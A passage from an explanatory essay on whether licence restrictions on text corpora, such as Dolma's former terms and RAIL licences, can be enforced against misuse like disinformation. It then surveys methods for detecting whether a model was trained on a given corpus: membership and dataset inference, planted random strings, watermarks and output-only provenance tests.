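The summary clearly states that "a model trained on some or all of our data" and any application containing such a model are derivatives. It also tells readers to rely on the full legal text, which is less clear.

That text defines data derivatives as modifications of the data and derivative works that are "considered copyrighted works under U.S. copyright laws." It defines model derivatives as altered versions of a licensed model and models trained to imitate one. Neither definition mentions a new model trained on a licensed corpus. To count as a data derivative, such a model would have to qualify as a copyrighted derivative work under U.S. law. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are largely not copyrightable. If they are right, a trained model is probably not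 a data derivative under this definition.

The agreement forbids anyone who downloads the corpus from using it for a listed purpose, including to train a model for that purpose. But if a model trained on the corpus doesn't count as a derivative, its maker has no duty to pass on the restrictions, and anyone who downloads the model may be free of them.

A contract can state explicitly how its terms apply to trained models. In a data-use agreement from Microsoft, the data provider licenses any rights it may have in the trained model to the user and claims none in what people develop with that model. AI2 could have explicitly extended its terms to trained models by naming them in its definition.

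### Dolma's change of licence

When AI2 released Dolma in August 2023, users accepted the medium-risk terms in its access form. They could not redistribute the corpus unmodified, but according to the datasheet by Soldaini and colleagues, users could release derivatives if they followed the rules on reporting, credit and forbidden uses.

C4, one of Dolma's sources, was already under ODC-BY, and the books from Project Gutenberg were in the public domain in the United States. AI2's restrictions did not apply to anyone who took these texts from the original sources.

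On 15 April 2024, AI2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY. AI2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used the corpus in unexpected ways, such as working out what data closed models might have learned from, training multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods. These researchers had told AI2 they needed a more flexible licence.

Dolma's old licence would have complicated some of this work, although the post doesn't identify the terms that caused trouble. As AI2 read the licence, anyone who trained a multilingual model on Dolma and other corpora would have had to impose the licence's list of forbidden uses on everyone who received the model. Researchers also couldn't give colleagues an exact copy of the corpus to check a result.

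The change also let people who already had Dolma use their copies under ODC-BY without downloading it again, and let those who had released derivatives choose a different licence for them. AI2 said it remained committed to responsible development and noted that it had removed hateful content, though with imperfect tools. It reported no breaches of the old terms, so the eight months under those terms provide no evidence that the restrictions stopped a misuser. Researchers' complaints do show that the restrictions caused them problems.

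McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) write in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the switch also enabled AI2 to release OLMo, the language model trained on Dolma, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The dates don't support this for the first OLMo model. Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) reported its release on 1 February, more than two months before the switch. AI2 didn't need its own permission to train on Dolma, and the switch put outside developers in a similar position.

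Baack and colleagues report that many people now believe Dolma is openly licensed throughout, although its ODC-BY licence covers only the collection and not the texts in it. They are concerned that users will misjudge their own copyright position, a risk unrelated to hate speech or fabricated news.

### Responsible AI Licenses

ImpACT is one of many licences that restrict how people use AI. The best-known group is Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. McDuff and colleagues trace the idea to 2018. Developers who worried about misuse often had to choose between releasing their work without restrictions and keeping it private. A licence that forbids certain uses gave them an alternative.

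BigScience, the workshop that built ROOTS, adopted a RAIL licence for its model BLOOM in 2022. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the workshop first considered a non-commercial licence. Its members found it hard to define a commercial application, and decided that other features of a use often mattered more for the risk of harm than whether it was commercial. They therefore listed forbidden uses, based on the model's documentation, research, participants' opinions and the planned EU AI Act.

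BLOOM's licence forbids people to generate or spread verifiably false information, among other uses. It applies to the model, not to the ROOTS corpus.

RAIL licences spread quickly among models. According to McDuff and colleagues, they covered 209 models on Hugging Face in September 2022, or 1% of those with a licence, and 41,700, or 24.0%, by January 2024. Image generators account for much of this growth, because the makers of the popular image model Stable Diffusion had chosen a RAIL licence.

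McDuff and colleagues (2025) put the share at 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 79,000. They describe adoption as increasing, and the number of models had risen, but the share had halved in under a year and a half because the number of models with other licences grew faster.

Use restrictions are less common for datasets than for models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted licences on Hugging Face up to April 2025. Licences written for machine learning, a category that includes RAIL, covered 9.2% of the datasets with a licence label, compared with 19.0% of the models. Only about a quarter of all datasets had a label, so these licences covered roughly 2% of all datasets. That figure includes images and other data as well as text.

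The available tools are also better suited to models than to datasets. McDuff and colleagues built a website that generates custom RAIL licences, and people used it to make 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025. Users can choose a licence for a model, source code or an application, but not for a dataset, although the designers had included data as a category in their 2024 proposal.

McDuff and colleagues want licence wording standardized. They sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 restrictions, and warned that so many variations could confuse users. This would be a particular problem for corpora, which often combine many sources. If each source had its own list of forbidden uses, anyone using the combined corpus would have to follow all of them.

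Open-source advocates object to licences that restrict use because they hold that people should be free to run software for any purpose. In their view, a ban on disinformation violates this principle even if everyone agrees that disinformation is bad. A badly worded clause could also forbid research such as that of Zellers and colleagues, who had to generate false articles to build their detector. A clause that bans false information only when someone intends to deceive or harm people would avoid this problem.

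Some developers have changed their minds about licence restrictions. McDuff and colleagues note that DeepSeek included restrictions in the licence for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. Stable Diffusion moved from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and then back.

### Whether a publisher can enforce the terms

In a December 2024 article, Henderson and Lemley found that no AI developer had gone to court to seek money or an order to stop a breach of its usage terms. Companies had only suspended some accounts. In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described such clauses as untested in court.

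Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits harassment, yet many people have used the model to make fake sexual images of real people, which gave developers opportunities to sue. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used open models in this way, under California's law against unfair business practices. The companies that had licensed the models did not bring the case.

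Henderson and Lemley think developers hold back mainly because the terms may, for several reasons, be unenforceable. Legal costs could also explain this restraint, but the two point out that some of these developers are among the world's largest companies.

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If model weights have no copyright protection, there may be nothing to license. A corpus publisher is in a slightly better position than a model developer, because it may own rights in the collection. But those rights are narrow, and they don't stop anyone from assembling similar text independently.

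US courts disagree on whether to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. A clause against disinformation may be easier to enforce than most, since it restricts a purpose and doesn't simply forbid copying. Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid building competing products to be even harder to enforce than terms on responsible use.

A contract also doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Suppose one person downloads a restricted corpus, trains a news generator and gives it to a second person, who publishes fabricated stories. The organisation that released the corpus might have a case against the first person. The second has agreed to nothing unless the first passed on the terms. In either case, the organisation would have to identify the people involved and prove that the generator was trained on its corpus.

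Even a valid claim might achieve little. AI2's agreements state that the damage from a breach may be impossible to measure in money, so they provide for court orders to stop the forbidden use. The agreements are governed by Washington State law, which is unlikely to deter a propagandist based in Russia.

Copyright owners have been much more successful. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under the permissive MIT licence. A Danish group representing rights holders forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement followed a ruling that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. These rights holders had a financial reason to sue and could show that they owned the books. A university that publishes a corpus with a clause against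 hate speech usually lacks both advantages.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. They have mixed feelings about the weakness of licence terms, because companies also use such terms to restrict competition and research. California's AI Transparency Act obliges certain AI providers to require licensees to preserve hidden labels in generated content. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, compared with ImpACT's 30 days.

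### How restrictions disappear

ImpACT and RAIL depend on each user passing the restrictions on to the next, but few users do. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models on Hugging Face and then to applications on GitHub. They judged that 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application violated the model's licence. Among applications that used models with a licence written for machine learning, only 0.4% kept a licence of that type.

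In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage, permissive licences reached the application 95.1% of the time. Every category with stronger obligations, including non-commercial and machine learning licences, did so less than 7% of the time.

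Machine learning licences carried over from dataset to model in 55.8% of cases, but from model to application in only 4.2%. If the two steps were independent, about 2% of the licences would carry over through both (0.558 × 0.042 ≈ 0.023). For example, the licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, lists forbidden uses, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence did not have a machine learning licence. Restrictions on data can also be lost earlier, between dataset and model. None of the 89 models built from Wukong100m, a dataset whose terms forbid commercial use and derivatives, had a licence of that type.

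*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences similarly tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people adapt one another's models.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and a program that only loads a model from Hugging Face may not need to adopt the model's terms. The count also depends on how researchers define a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's compatibility rules to the same links between models and applications, the violation rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%, because those rules largely ignore licences written for AI. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so nobody knows what happened to the restrictions on most corpora.

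Still, a person who downloads one of these applications may see no sign that the original publisher prohibited disinformation. This makes the legal problem worse, because a court is unlikely to hold people to terms they never saw.

Model developers often drop even simple credit requirements. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets and models under three permissive software licences. When a dataset came with a full licence and copyright notice, only 27.59% of the models trained on it preserved the notice. The study did not cover ODC-BY, but developers may well overlook that licence's credit requirement too.

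Most of this loss is probably due to carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who can't meet a licence's conditions often choose a familiar permissive label or none at all. They advise rights holders who need compliance to add a contract or gated access.

### The case for unenforced terms

Jernite and colleagues hoped that the use restrictions in BLOOM's licence would dissuade people from harmful applications and inform future regulation. McDuff and colleagues argue that licences can fill a gap while governments develop regulation. They also want better ways to trace models and their output, and places where the public can report violations. Supporters of use restrictions don't claim that a licence will stop a determined propagandist.

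A licence can influence people who care about rules. An employee asked to build something deceptive can point to a clause that forbids it, and a company's lawyers may reject a project that violates the licence. France's centre of expertise for digital regulation, PEReN, prefers open models whose licences forbid unethical use, so such terms might affect which models public bodies choose. But there is little evidence that these licences change behaviour. McDuff and colleagues counted how many developers adopted them, but did not measure whether they changed anyone's plans.

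A clause restricting use can also help a website that hosts models. Hugging Face spent days deciding what to do about GPT-4chan, and part of the argument was over whether the model had legitimate uses. If the /pol/ corpus's terms had clearly banned using it for harassment, its publishers could have complained that the model's maker had broken them, and Hugging Face could have acted without waiting for a court or settling the argument. Removing the model would not have recalled copies already downloaded, but it would have made the model harder for casual users to find.

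These benefits require only modest terms. A publisher could forbid deception and harassment, make an exception for research, and state that the ban covers models trained on the corpus. These terms would have burdened Dolma's users less than AI2's ban on sharing copies and its reporting requirement. They would also have addressed hate speech, which AI2's list omitted.

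## Detecting that a model was trained on a restricted corpus

A publisher that wants to enforce a ban on misuse must first show that a particular model was trained on its corpus. Few developers disclose their training data, and those who have broken the terms have a strong reason not to. Researchers have therefore tested models for traces of their training text. Most were concerned with copyright or privacy, but a publisher worried about hate speech could use the same tests.

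### Testing a single text

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it learns from, so the simplest test compares the model's loss on the text in question with its loss on similar text that it can't have been trained on. The tester needs the probability that the model gives each token. Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't reveal it.

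Researchers usually report the AUC of such a test, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, comparing losses scored 0.516 for the largest model (12 billion parameters). The best test, which also subtracted a second model's loss, scored 0.579.

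One reason these tests work poorly is that developers usually train on a huge corpus about once, so a single article hardly changes the model. The tests worked better on models that had gone through the same text several times, and worse when the developers had removed duplicates. Another reason is that unseen text overlaps with training text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also occurred in the Pile, a training corpus. News articles probably overlap too, since many newspapers print the same agency reports.

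Earlier studies had reported much better results, but Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that the comparison was flawed because the training texts were older Wikipedia articles and the unseen texts were newer ones. When Maini and colleagues replaced the training texts with older articles that the model had not trained on, the test still gave an AUC of 0.7 because it was detecting the age of the articles.

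### What stronger tests have found

A better test compares the suspect model with reference models whose training data the tester knows. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on samples of C4. The test's AUC still stayed below 0.7 for every model trained once on the usual amount of text for its size. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half as much text raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. No publisher could afford to train thousands of reference models to check one suspect model.

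Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the trace of a single document more directly. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of training for AI2's OLMo 2 1B model, using AI2's published records to feed in the same text in the same order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly inserted one document from each pair. AI2's original model, trained without the insertions, was an almost perfect reference.

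For new documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If 0.2% of the documents a publisher checked had been in the training data, more than 99% of those the test flagged at that threshold would be false alarms.

Papers were much easier to detect when they were repeated in the training data. The test caught about 79% of those inserted eight times, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training to turn the model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place, so that step would not hide the evidence. Further training on other text erased more of it, and documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

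A more serious problem was that the model also became better at predicting scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. The average loss on these papers fell by 0.042, while inserting a paper lowered its loss by a further 0.023. A suspiciously low loss on a publisher's news articles may therefore mean only that the model trained on other news articles.

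### Pooling evidence from many texts

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that a tester has pairs of similar texts, one from the corpus and one not. Let d be the average difference in score between the two, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ (2.49 / d)²

for an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the OLMo experiment d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough. When the researchers used a weaker reference, the public version of the model from before the final stage, they needed 87.

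Maini and colleagues developed a version that needs no such reference. The owner of a collection supplies some texts that the developer may have used and some unpublished texts from the same source. The tester computes 52 membership scores for each text and uses half of the texts to learn which scores separate the two groups. A statistical test on the other half then shows whether the groups differ. With 1,000 texts, this method gave p-values below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, some below 10⁻³⁰. It raised no false alarms when the model had been trained on neither group.

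The method needs the model's loss, and the unpublished texts must resemble the published ones in every other way. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the original source may no longer be available to supply such texts. This would be a problem for the /pol/ corpus, since the old threads are gone and newer posts would differ in date and subject.

A publisher can prepare for such a test by leaving a random sample of documents out of the release. With a news corpus, the omitted articles would still be on the newspapers' websites, so a developer who had crawled those sites independently would probably have trained on the released and omitted articles equally. A difference in how the model handles the two groups would therefore point to the corpus itself. It would not show who had broken the terms, however, because corpora often include other corpora. A model trained on Dolma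 could test positive for C4 even if its developer had never downloaded C4.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers using ordinary membership or dataset inference can't know how often they would accuse an innocent developer unless they retrain the suspect model without the disputed text. Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts doesn't solve this, because other people write about what appears in print. A model trained only on reviews and fan pages would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a name J. K. Rowling had rejected.

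### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to plant something meaningless, chosen at random, that nobody would quote. A publisher could carry out the test as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random strings of the same length.
2. Draw one at random, insert it into the corpus and keep the other 999 secret.
3. After release, compute the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings and rank them from lowest to highest.

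If the model never trained on the planted string, that string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The chance that it comes first is then 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the publisher draws one of N strings and accepts any of the top k places as proof, the risk of a false accusation is at most

k / N

This holds however the model was trained, because the draw was random. But the risk of a false match applies to each model tested, so a publisher that checked all of the roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face would expect about 650 false matches. It would need far more than 1,000 candidate strings to avoid them.

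The arithmetic limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a model trained on the corpus. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted strings in books used to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens. Strings of 100 tokens, each repeated 1,000 times in one book, gave an AUC of 0.748. With 100 repetitions the AUC fell to 0.639, and strings of 25 tokens stayed close to chance even with 1,000. At an AUC of 0.748, a planted string has a lower loss than about three-quarters of the unplanted ones on average, which is far from ranking first. A publisher would probably have to plant many strings and pool the results.

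Larger models retain random-looking strings better. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on random-looking codes that already occurred in its training data, and counted the occurrences with the ROOTS search tool. The test was reliable for codes that occurred more than about 90 times, and for some of the longest codes, 12 occurrences were enough.

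Removing repeated passages from the corpus would remove the strings, but Meeus and colleagues note that developers usually remove duplicate documents instead, which leaves the strings in place. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses making each copy slightly different so that it survives stricter cleaning, but notes that someone who knows about the strings could still remove them. A website publisher can hide a string where only a crawler will find it, but anyone can search the plain text of a released corpus for odd passages that recur.

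The method does not suit a corpus released as a list of links, such as Vārta, because users download the articles from other people's websites, where the corpus's publisher cannot plant a string. Even in a full-text release, someone who took only part of the corpus could easily miss the string. If 1,000 of Vārta's 41.8 million articles contained it, a random sample of 10,000 articles for fine-tuning would include 0.24 copies on average, so most samples would have none.

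Planted strings are more promising for gated corpora. The publisher could put a different string in each recipient's copy, and a match would point to the person who broke the terms or leaked the files. But two recipients could find the strings by comparing their copies.

### Watermarked text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model's operator adds to its output. In one common method, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list," a random part of the vocabulary, and the program makes green tokens slightly more likely to come next. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

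In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a second model trained on the watermarked text picks up some of this preference. They used Llama 2 to write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures with different shares of watermarked text. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

The green list covered a quarter of the vocabulary. For a model that had not trained on watermarked text, the number of green tokens among N scored tokens has an average of N/4 and a standard deviation of

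√(N × 0.25 × 0.75)

Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens on open models. A sample of that size would contain an average of 56,250 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 205. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires a count about 4.3 standard deviations above that average, which means a rise in the green share from 25% to only 25.4%. The calculation is valid only if the tester skips repeated token sequences. When the researchers ran the test without their full set of precautions, it wrongly flagged models that had never trained on watermarked text.

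Researchers who had the suspect model's weights reached p-values below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of its training text was watermarked, without knowing which texts the developer had used. When they could only send prompts and read the answers, they needed about 10% watermarked text and had to generate about 1.5 million tokens. If they also had a record of the training texts, 1% was enough in both cases.

Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the evidence but did not eliminate it. In one test, the average p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Sander and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so their percentages may not apply to pretraining, which uses a much larger corpus, usually for a single pass.

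This method also requires text written by a language model. The SYNTH team could have watermarked its corpus, since language models generated it. The publisher of a human-written news corpus would need a model to rewrite the articles, which would make them less useful to researchers and could introduce errors.

### When only the output is public

Propagandists publish articles and posts but usually keep the model private, as CopyCop's operators appear to do. An investigator who has only the articles can't compute the model's loss on a planted string or any other text, which rules out most of these tests. The weaker watermark test also requires someone to send the model suitable prompts. Sander and colleagues found that looking for the watermark in a trained model's ordinary output was ineffective.

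A few methods need only a model's output. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews or news articles and had it generate a similar amount of text. From this text, they inferred which texts had been in the training data with an AUC of 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. To be detected equally well, a planted text had to occur eight times as often in the training data as when they could examine the model itself.

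Strange strings are the easiest to detect inside a model, but they were a poor choice for detection from generated text because the model seldom repeated anything like them in normal writing. Texts with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending worked better. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a newer method that fine-tunes another model on the generated text to detect fainter traces.

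These experiments were much easier than a real investigation because the researchers knew that all the text came from one model and had fine-tuned that model on a small collection. A propagandist's articles may come from several models, with people editing the output, and may cover subjects unlike anything in the suspected corpus.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers a case closer to this one, in which a developer suspects that a social media bot runs on a version of its open-weight model. Models retain more of what they trained on last, so their output is weakly related to the order of their training data. The developer can repeat the last part of training with the text in a different order and check whether the original model predicts the bot's posts better than the retrained copies do. This can work with a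 few hundred tokens. A version without retraining takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

However, the test identifies a known model and requires the exact order of its training data. It could help AI2 show that a bot runs on a version of OLMo, but not that a propagandist had trained a new model on Dolma, because only the propagandist would know the order of that model's training data.

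Investigators could use the stronger tests if they obtained the model. Maini and colleagues imagine a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, gaining access to a company's model to settle a dispute. That could work against a company that sells a model openly and denies where its training text came from, but it is unlikely to work against an operation such as CopyCop. A misuser may also publish the weights, as Kilcher did with GPT-4chan, although no test was needed in that case because he had named the dataset.
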